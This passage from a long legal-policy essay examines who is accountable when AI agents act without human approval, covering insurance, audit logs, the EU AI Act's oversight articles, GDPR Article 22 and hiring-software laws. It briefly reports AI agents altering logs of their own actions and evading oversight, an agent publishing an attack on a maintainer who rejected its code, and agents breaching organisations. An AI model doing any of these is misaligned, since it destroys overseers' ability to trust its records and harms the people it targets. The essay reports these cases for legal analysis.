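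None of this affects the €400,000, because general liability insurance does not usually cover money that a business has simply lost. The clinic would turn to its crime policy, where human review can matter a great deal. If a fraudster impersonated the supplier and emailed new bank details, many crime policies would cover the loss, but some pay only if an employee relied on the message in good faith. Insurers can also require someone to verify the new details first, typically by calling the supplier on a number already on file. If an agent read the email and paid, no employee was deceived and nobody called the supplier. If the agent picked the wrong account without any fraud, the policy probably does not apply.

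Specialised insurance for AI is available. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. It pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, arranges insurance for agents that have passed an audit against its own standard. The voice-software company ElevenLabs announced in February 2026 that it had obtained such a policy for its agents.

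Here the insurer relies mainly on tests of the agent rather than on a person who approves each action. That suits a deployer that has removed approvals, but the deployer needs to check what triggers payment. If a policy pays only when an agent falls below its tested accuracy, it would not cover a dangerous mistake by an agent that has always made one in 50,000 renewals, because that rate is expected. If an insurer does compensate the clinic, it normally takes over the clinic's claim against the software company, which is subject to the same €24,000 cap.

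### What a log has to show

Before any of these limits matter, someone has to prove what happened. Without a record of approval, the clinic needs a log of which agent acted, for whom and with what permission, because an ordinary payment record shows only which account sent the money and how much.

Who is responsible depends on the details of the payment. If the log identifies the agent's version, the clinic may discover that the software company replaced the model the night before the payment. A record of the permissions in force would show whether the agent broke a spending limit or the clinic had never set one. The clinic also needs the invoice and emails that the agent read, because one of them may have contained false bank details or hidden instructions.

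Much of this material may be on the software vendor's servers. Clifford Chance warn that older contracts often give the customer no right to see an agent's logs or get the vendor's help with an investigation, even though the customer must explain the agent's behaviour to regulators and courts. A court can order disclosure only of records that exist, and those records must also be trustworthy. A log is weak evidence of what an agent did if the agent could alter it, as OpenAI's agents altered theirs during the attack on Hugging Face.

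Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, the EU AI Act will require providers to build those systems so that they automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The provider and the deployer will each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The clinic's prescription agent might also qualify, as part of a medical device, but software that orders gloves or pays invoices generally does not. The Act would therefore not have required a log of the €400,000 payment.

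Even for high-risk systems, the Act mostly describes what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must name the people who verified the results. The Act has no equivalent list for a prescription agent, so the agent's log could comply without showing who gave it permission to renew prescriptions.

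Six months is also short compared with the time a victim has to sue. In Germany, she usually has three years, counted from the end of the year in which she learned of the harm and who was responsible. A patient who spends seven months recovering before she sees a lawyer may find that the clinic has lawfully deleted the log. Deleting it would look much more suspicious if she had already asked the clinic to preserve it.

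### Agents with someone else's login

An agent often acts through an employee's account because that is the quickest way to set it up. If the clinic's agent logs in as the purchasing manager and sends €400,000 to a stranger, the bank's records will show that she sent it, even if she was asleep at the time. Unless the clinic can separate her actions from the agent's, the log is misleading, and she may take the blame for a payment she never saw.

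OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, offers a solution by distinguishing impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, software receives a digital credential that makes it indistinguishable from the user, whereas in delegation the credential identifies both the user and the software acting for her. A payment system that accepted only delegated credentials from agents could record "the ordering agent, acting for the purchasing manager", and the clinic could cancel the agent's access without locking the manager out.

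Banks have the same problem on a larger scale. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts. But PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. This partly explains the banks' new terms, because a bank that can't tell an agent that exceeded its instructions from a customer who regrets a purchase has an obvious reason to make the customer pay in both cases.

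Several companies are building ways to record that authorisation. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. Under it, if a user will not be present for a purchase, she digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy and within what limits. A shop or bank can later compare the purchase with the signed statement. Meta is developing a protocol with Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. Hong reports that this protocol covers how a personal agent identifies itself and obtains its user's permission. These records would replace much of the evidence that an approval used to supply. They do not prove that the user understood the limits she signed, and they are useful only if both sides have adopted the same system.

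### Chains of agents from different firms

Proof becomes harder when agents deal with one another. Suppose the clinic's agent asks another company's purchasing agent for 500 boxes of gloves, and that agent places the order with the supplier's sales agent. The clinic's log accurately shows a request for 500, but the supplier's log accurately shows an order for 5,000. To find the mistake, someone must also obtain the purchasing company's log and match all three records to the same transaction.

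That requires an identifier that stays with the order as it passes between companies, and clocks that roughly agree. Delegated credentials can help, because the 2020 standard allows a credential to list earlier actors in a chain. But the purchasing company has to pass that information on and keep its records, and the clinic may have no contract requiring the company to do either. If the company kept no records, the clinic can show that the error probably happened at that company, but not whether the agent misread the number or an outsider altered it.

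### An agent with no known operator

All these records help a victim only if the victim can find the agent's owner. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), by Scott Shambaugh, describes a case where the victim could not. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib's code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project required a human to be involved in contributions. The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh, whom it accused of prejudice and insecurity in a blog post.

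Nobody knew whose agent it was. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, so no central operator could look up the owner or switch the agent off. Later that month, someone claiming to be the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh without giving a name and said they had supervised it very little and had not told it to write the post.

The problem here is proof rather than liability. The agent had an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub's terms allow automated accounts only if a person sets them up and takes responsibility for what they do. So somebody had accepted responsibility, but Shambaugh could not tell who. An American victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a website to disclose who registered the account. This is slow and expensive, and may produce only a disposable email address.

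Agents can do much more damage than publishing an angry blog post. Hong cites a September 2026 research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it after OpenAI came forward. But criminals who run open-source agents on rented or stolen computers have no reason to come forward, and will not sign up for a protocol that identifies them.

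## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Liability law decides who pays after something goes wrong, while the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules in advance for how companies build and run certain AI systems. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 covers how the provider (the developer) designs these systems for human oversight, and Article 26 covers how the deployer uses them. Together they require a deployer to have someone who can understand, watch and overrule the system. With one exception, they don't require anyone to approve each action.

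### Article 14 clause by clause

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14. The current text has five paragraphs and appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online edition of the law as of 27 July.

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including a suitable interface, so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. An agent that works in the background, with no screen showing what it is doing, would probably fail this requirement no matter how diligent the deployer's staff were.

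Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity. Financial loss is not on the list, so Article 14 does not address harms like the clinic's €400,000 payment to a stranger.

Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a hiring agent could make the software hold every rejection until a recruiter approves it. If the risks are low enough, the provider could instead tell employers to check a sample of rejections every week.

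Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

(a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;

(b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong;

(c) interpret the output correctly;

(d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;

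(e) intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The last two are harder to provide for an agent than for software that only gives advice. A recruiter can ignore a bad score, but if an agent has already emailed the rejection, she has to apologise and hope the candidate is still interested. Stopping safely can also be awkward, because an agent that halts halfway through updating 500 patient files may leave some with the new dose and others with the old one.

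Paragraph 4 covers much of what makes oversight meaningful, including information, skill and the power to change the result. But it does not mention time, and an overseer can satisfy it without ever overruling the system.

Paragraph 5 contains the exception, which covers remote biometric identification systems. These identify people without their active involvement, for instance by comparing faces in a camera feed with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most serious cases.

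For other systems, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that the need for prior approval depends on the provider's risk assessment. If the remaining risk is acceptable without approval, nobody has to approve the action. If an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or rights, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and the agent needs something like a confirmation prompt. The clinic's prescription renewals probably need one, at least when a patient's medicines have changed, because nobody can undo a dose the patient has swallowed.

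In an extreme form of oversight, people may never look at individual decisions. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, describes a system that decides employees' pay rises while people check only that the overall results stay within some level of parity. The check could reveal that women were getting smaller rises than men, but it would miss an employee who got no rise because of a typing error. Article 14 does not plainly rule out this arrangement, though data protection law has separate rules for solely automated decisions.

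### Agents that evade their overseers

Even a well-designed stop button is little use if the overseer doesn't know that something is wrong. Nannini and colleagues warn that agents built on language models may evade oversight. Their training text contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and later training by trial and error may have rewarded them for getting around human or automated checks. Such a model might evade its overseers even if its instructions forbid it. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions during the attack on Hugging Face.

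Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend controls outside the model. An agent told not to delete emails may still delete them, but one with read-only access to the mailbox cannot. A payment system that releases money only after a person confirms is also safer than an agent instructed to ask first.

Frequent approvals can slow an agent down so much that the organisation is tempted to remove them. Nannini and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent waiting for approval should continue with any work that does not depend on the answer. For example, an agent could keep paying routine invoices while a manager looks into an unusual one.

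Nannini and colleagues' most severe conclusion is that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts, meaning that it changes during use, and the provider cannot trace the changes. Without that record, the provider cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when the provider assessed it. Human approval would not solve the problem by itself, because the reviewer would be overseeing a system whose behaviour the provider could no longer document.

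### What deployers must do

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Beyond these duties, they are largely free to organise oversight as they see fit.

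"Authority" and "support" are the most important words in Article 26 for accountability. If a recruiter can formally overrule the agent but needs a director's signature each time, a regulator could reasonably conclude that she lacks authority. Support presumably includes enough time to do the job, although the article does not specify how much.

Dividing oversight between the provider and the deployer creates problems. A provider may supply a working override button, but the deployer may put an intern in charge who is afraid to use it. Or the deployer may assign an experienced doctor, but the software doesn't show her which medicines it checked. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that the way the Act divides these duties is one reason it only partly achieves what people hope for from oversight. They also criticise the lack of rules on oversight within organisations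 and on how long oversight should last.

### Which agents are high-risk

The Act does not define "AI agent". Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use rather than the technology inside it. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk and one that summarises meetings is not, even if both run on the same model. Article 6 sets out two ways an agent can be classed as high-risk.

The first is for products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale. The clinic's prescription agent would probably qualify if it counts as a medical device. However, the July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where a product's own safety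 law already gives equivalent protection.

The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. Ordering gloves and paying invoices are not on the list. If the clinic also asked its agent to choose which nurses to interview, that use would be covered because Annex III includes recruitment.

The clinic's agent may be a general-purpose product that nobody designed for recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, classify such products by their intended purpose, which depends on how the provider describes them in manuals, contracts and advertising. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of its intended purpose and the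 agent is high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes the agent for ranking CVs.

The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), calls this a very significant expansion of the rules, which could now reach general-purpose chatbots and agents and the companies that use them. Providers could respond by excluding high-risk uses everywhere, but that could leave the clinic worse off. According to the European Commission, a deployer can take on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If the clinic used an agent for recruitment against the provider's clear instructions, the clinic could become responsible for meeting Article 14's design requirements. A small clinic can hardly redesign a model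 it rents, so it would need to buy a proper recruitment product or do without one.

### Exceptions, and the effect of adding a reviewer

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The Commission's draft interprets these conditions narrowly because the rules protect fundamental rights.

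| Exception | An example that could qualify | An example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade level | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Replacing the decision with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed benefit decisions with earlier ones | Evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics at the same time |
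| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or likely performance at work. An agent that judges which nurses deserve an interview is profiling them, so the exceptions will mostly apply to clerical software.

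A provider also cannot avoid high-risk status by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change the system's purpose, and that human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems. The Commission gives the example of a tool that scores and ranks job candidates for recruiters, who can override it. The tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Human involvement matters to the classification only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

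This seems right, and it prevents a company from avoiding the rules by paying someone to click "approve". Conversely, if the clinic stops reviewing its glove orders, the ordering agent does not become high-risk, because its purpose has not changed.

A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents. If one agent extracts information from CVs, a second scores the candidates and a third books interviews, the Commission would assess the three as a single system. An agent that only converts file formats might be exempt by itself, but not as part of a group whose joint output influences who gets hired.

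Providers decide whether an exception applies, so they have an incentive to interpret it broadly. But they must document their reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment simplified registration but kept the requirement. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

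### Postponement to 2027 and 2028

The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment cites the late arrival of technical standards, meant to show providers how to comply, as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covered quality management.

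Until those dates, the Act does not require deployers to assign anyone to oversee a high-risk system. Article 4 does require them to promote "AI literacy", the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly, but the amendment weakened this duty. According to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke, companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

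A company that uses an agent to reject job applicants in December 2026 therefore has to offer its recruiters some training or information about AI. The Act does not yet require the company to give any recruiter the power to overrule the agent. Other laws still apply, including negligence, discrimination and data protection law.

High-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the new rules unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission's draft, which predates the final amendment, gives the original date of 2 August 2026 as the cut-off. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption may not last long for commercial agents, because a provider that keeps replacing the underlying model could easily make a significant change.

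### Fines and civil claims

Once the rules apply, a provider or deployer that breaches its oversight duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A clinic with a turnover of €5 million could therefore face a fine of up to €150,000.

None of this money goes to the victim. As Corrêa and colleagues note, the Act does not directly regulate liability, and it gives victims no general right to damages. A person seriously affected by a decision can often demand an explanation of an Annex III system's role in it. This provides the explanation that accountability requires, but the person would need to rely on another law to get compensation.

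A breach of the Act could still help an injured person in court, because it may trigger the new product liability directive's presumption that the product was defective. A prescription agent that no doctor could stop or override might well fall under that presumption. However, the presumption helps only against a manufacturer, and most of Article 26 concerns deployers.

The effect of a breach on a claim against a deployer depends on national law. In Germany, a company that culpably breaches a law intended to protect particular people generally has to compensate them for the resulting harm. German courts have yet to settle whether Articles 14 and 26 are laws of this kind. In other countries, a breach may only be evidence of carelessness. Either way, the victim would usually have to show that proper oversight would have made a difference. The clinic's patient should be able to show this fairly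 easily, since a competent doctor who read her file would have noticed the second medicine. But if she fell ill in 2027, she could not rely on a breach of either article, because the Act's rules for medical devices would not yet apply.

### Fink's objection and the case for Article 14

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, is sceptical of how much Article 14 can achieve. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a chapter Fink published in May and a related podcast. Civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the time or understanding to influence them. Fink describes this as setting the human up for failure. According to Nannini and colleagues, Fink also warns that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented.

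This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Fink is also concerned that having a human reviewer could weaken other safeguards and make the system less safe overall. An organisation with a reviewer may feel that it can spend less on testing. More errors then reach the reviewer, who will miss some of them and take the blame.

The Act partly addresses both concerns. Its duties and fines fall on providers and deployers, not on the employee who reviews the results. It also requires accuracy and risk management separately from human oversight, so a provider cannot lawfully skip testing just because a doctor will check the results. But the Act does not stop an employer from disciplining the doctor, or a patient from suing her.

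Corrêa and colleagues see an advantage in the feature that worries Fink. An AI system cannot be liable, so a human overseer makes it easier to hold someone responsible, such as a health professional who confirms a mistaken diagnosis. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because holding the professional responsible is fair if she had a real chance to catch the mistake, but not if she had only eight seconds to do so.

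The best argument for Articles 14 and 26 is that they make it legally relevant whether a reviewer was able to oversee the system properly. Without them, a doctor's hasty approval is mainly evidence against the doctor. Once they apply, it can also be evidence that the clinic failed to support her, or that the provider sold a system nobody could properly oversee. If a company appointed a powerless reviewer to protect itself, the appointment would be proof of the company's own breach.

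Human oversight may also be useful for more than catching errors. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a struggling student and learns about a learning disability or problems at home that rigidly applied standards might not account for. Fink thinks people are bad at checking whether algorithms are accurate, but agrees that a human overseer can listen to the people affected. This is a good reason to have someone available to hear complaints, but a weaker reason to require that person to approve hundreds of routine outputs.

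Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. The 2025 position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. With a checklist, the clinic might pass by producing a training certificate and a screenshot of the stop button. In an experiment, testers could add dangerous renewals to the doctor's queue and count how many she stopped. The European standard on human oversight, which could help settle what regulators expect, was still unfinished in October 2026.

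## Laws that apply only when no human takes part

Unlike the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, several laws impose duties only when software makes a decision alone or nearly alone, so a company can avoid those duties by adding a human reviewer. Most of these laws cover decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant, so they do not apply to the clinic's glove order or its misdirected payment.

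### An employer with and without a reviewer

Suppose the clinic is in Britain and 1,000 people apply for its nursing jobs. An AI agent scores the applications, invites 100 people to interview and rejects the other 900. Under UK data protection law, the clinic's duties depend on whether a recruiter plays a meaningful part in each decision.

| Duty to applicants | Agent rejects alone | Recruiter genuinely decides |
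|---|---|---|
| Give information about the automated decision | Yes | No |
| Let them comment on it | Yes | No |
| Have a person review it on request | Yes | No |
| Let them contest it | Yes | No |
| Meet extra conditions if the decision uses health or other sensitive data | Yes | No |
| Obey discrimination law and general data protection law | Yes | Yes |

If a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing all 900 rejections takes 75 hours. If the agent rejects people on its own and 27 of them ask for a human review, at 20 minutes each, the clinic spends nine hours on reviews, plus some time on notices and procedures. If a recruiter instead clicks "confirm" every five seconds, all 900 take 75 minutes, and the clinic can then claim that a human made every decision.

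The numbers are invented, but they show that employers mostly have an incentive to provide nominal oversight. Real review costs more than complying with the duties it removes, so an employer that only wants to save money would not choose it. A token reviewer is the cheapest option as long as courts and regulators accept the reviewer's clicks as human decisions.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

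Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

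The rules are stricter for health data, which the clinic's prescription agent uses. A solely automated decision based on such data generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Renewing a prescription is probably a significant decision, so a clinic in the EU that removed doctors' approval without asking patients may have broken Article 22. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for harm that a breach causes, and the clinic would have to prove that it was not responsible. The patient who fell ill could therefore have a claim without having to prove carelessness. If a doctor had clicked "approve", the clinic would argue that Article 22 did not apply because the decision was not solely automated.

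In guidelines from 2018, EU data protection regulators warned that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and said that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA kept the details secret and argued that it only supplied information, while the bank made the decision.

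The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank could not have explained the score.

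Under SCHUFA, a credit score can count as the decision even when a bank employee is free to approve a loan despite a low score, if employees almost never do so. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could appoint trained overseers and satisfy the AI Act but still be making automated decisions under Article 22. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores for job applicants, if employers follow them closely. The court did not specify how closely, so an employer whose recruiters overrule one rejection in ten cannot be sure whether the scores count as decisions.

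### Uber's claim of human review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human reviewers more directly in April 2023. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and permanently removed them from its platform. Uber said that employees in a specialist risk team had investigated, and that at least two of them had to agree before it removed a driver. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021.

The appeal court considered the human role in Uber's removal of the drivers little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its employees had, or that they had much influence on the outcome, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before removing them. The court therefore treated the removals as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. Later that year, another Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not explained them adequately and ordered it to pay €584,000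 in penalties.

In a parallel case against Ola, a ride-hailing company that operated in London, the appeal court ordered the company to explain automated decisions that used profiles of drivers, including a score for the likelihood of fraud. The lower court had found that no human took part when Ola's system made deductions from drivers' earnings.

Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. The Amsterdam court largely avoided this problem by expecting the evidence from Uber, which employed the reviewers and kept the records. A company that wants to rely on human review therefore needs to show what its reviewers knew and did, not just put two names on a form.

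In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling drivers enough about it. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, says in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber disagrees, and a spokesperson quoted in Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* said the company's policies include human reviews.

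The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The fine may be overturned. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions an analysis that found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. Even so, Uber's fine is about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover, far more than most companies could hope to save by skipping human review.

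### The proposal to relax Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. According to PPC Land, the new text would list the conditions under which companies may automate decisions, instead of giving individuals a right not to be subject to automated decisions. A company could also automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

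The change may not happen. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the European digital rights network EDRi, reports that a first compromise text among national governments dropped it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments agreed on their position in October 2026 and will now negotiate with the European Parliament. The current Article 22 applies until they agree on a new law.

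Relaxing the article would help accountability in one way, because a company that may openly automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a person made it. But applicants would depend more on reviews after the decision, which help only those who know about them and ask. PPC Land cites a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

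Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, employers can generally automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in the table above. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can also specify what counts as meaningful through regulations, which need Parliament's approval.

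The test for human involvement is much weaker for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The rules would therefore not apply if an official could have intervened but never looked at the case. If Parliament had used this wording for employers, an employer could defeat the applicants' challenge by pointing to the recruiter who clicks every five seconds.

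For everyone else, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has drafted a demanding interpretation. Under its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should be trained to understand the system, consider the relevant data and have authority to change the result before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so a manager who checks one rejection in 20 has not been involved in the other 19. Designing the system beforehand does not count either, so the clinic's managers could not claim to have decided on each applicant just by choosing the agent's scoring criteria.

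For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. He has been trained to review everyone, but he studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though he made genuine decisions about other people in the same round of hiring.

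This is a problem for rejected candidates because employers that believed a human was deciding had not set up the required safeguards, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. The ICO's *Key findings* also describe a tension between efficiency and genuine review at organisations that intended to stay outside the rules, most noticeably when they rejected people. That is fairly direct evidence of the incentive, though the employers were volunteers and the ICO was not auditing them. The ICO gathered the evidence before the new rules took full effect, so the findings cannot show whether employers pretend less now that they can automate more openly.

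The ICO now tells employers that they can either involve a person meaningfully in each decision or automate it and provide the safeguards. Its guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final, and its report of 13 November 2026, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described that guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code is due to follow, and the law firm Arnold & Porter expects in *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) that courts will have to take the code into account.

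### California's narrower definition

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover hiring, pay, lending, housing, education and healthcare, but only at businesses large enough, or handling enough personal data, to fall under the state's privacy law.

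The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that it uses the technology's output "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If nobody meets all three conditions, the business must tell people about the technology beforehand and explain its use on request. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

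Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that is a key factor in it. The regulator removed this category in 2025 after businesses objected to the cost. As a result, the clinic may now fall outside the rules even if its recruiter relies heavily on the agent's scores, provided that she really analyses each application. She cannot do that in five seconds per application, but the rules set no minimum time, and a regulator would need the employer's records to find out how long she took.

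Another set of California rules, on employment discrimination, has applied since October 2025 to systems that make a decision or help a person make one. An employer cannot avoid these rules by adding a human reviewer, so a rejected applicant may have a discrimination claim even if the privacy rules do not apply.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The law does not set a minimum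 ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software.

The law applies only if the software's output serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's implementing rules narrow this phrase, which could otherwise cover a score that a recruiter merely consults, to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give at least as much weight to something else, such as the CV.

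For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the documents the law requires. The students found bias audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The study cannot show whether the other 373 employers broke the law or used token reviewers to avoid it. An employer without a published audit may not use hiring software at all. It may use software but have recruiters who give more weight to other things, or recruiters who follow the scores while the employer maintains that they don't. It may also be ignoring the law. Applicants cannot distinguish these cases by looking at the employers' websites. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", and it exists because employers themselves decide whether the law covers their software. Counting the token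 reviewers would require internal records, such as how long recruiters spent on each application and how often they departed from the score.

The city has such investigative options but has made little use of them, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Part of the reason was the city's helpline, which misdirected most of the auditors' test calls about hiring software. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about software that the employer never told them about.

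## How much checking human reviewers do

Suppose the clinic reconsiders and hires one person to approve everything its agent does. The agent takes 4,000 actions a day, and she spends six hours a day reviewing them:

6 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 4,000 actions = 5.4 seconds per action

Suppose also that 1% of the actions are wrong and that she catches a quarter of those. She stops 10 of the day's 40 errors, and the other 30 go out with her approval. A real clinic could easily count its agent's actions and its reviewer's hours, but it would seldom know how many errors the reviewer misses.

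### Approval requests from coding agents

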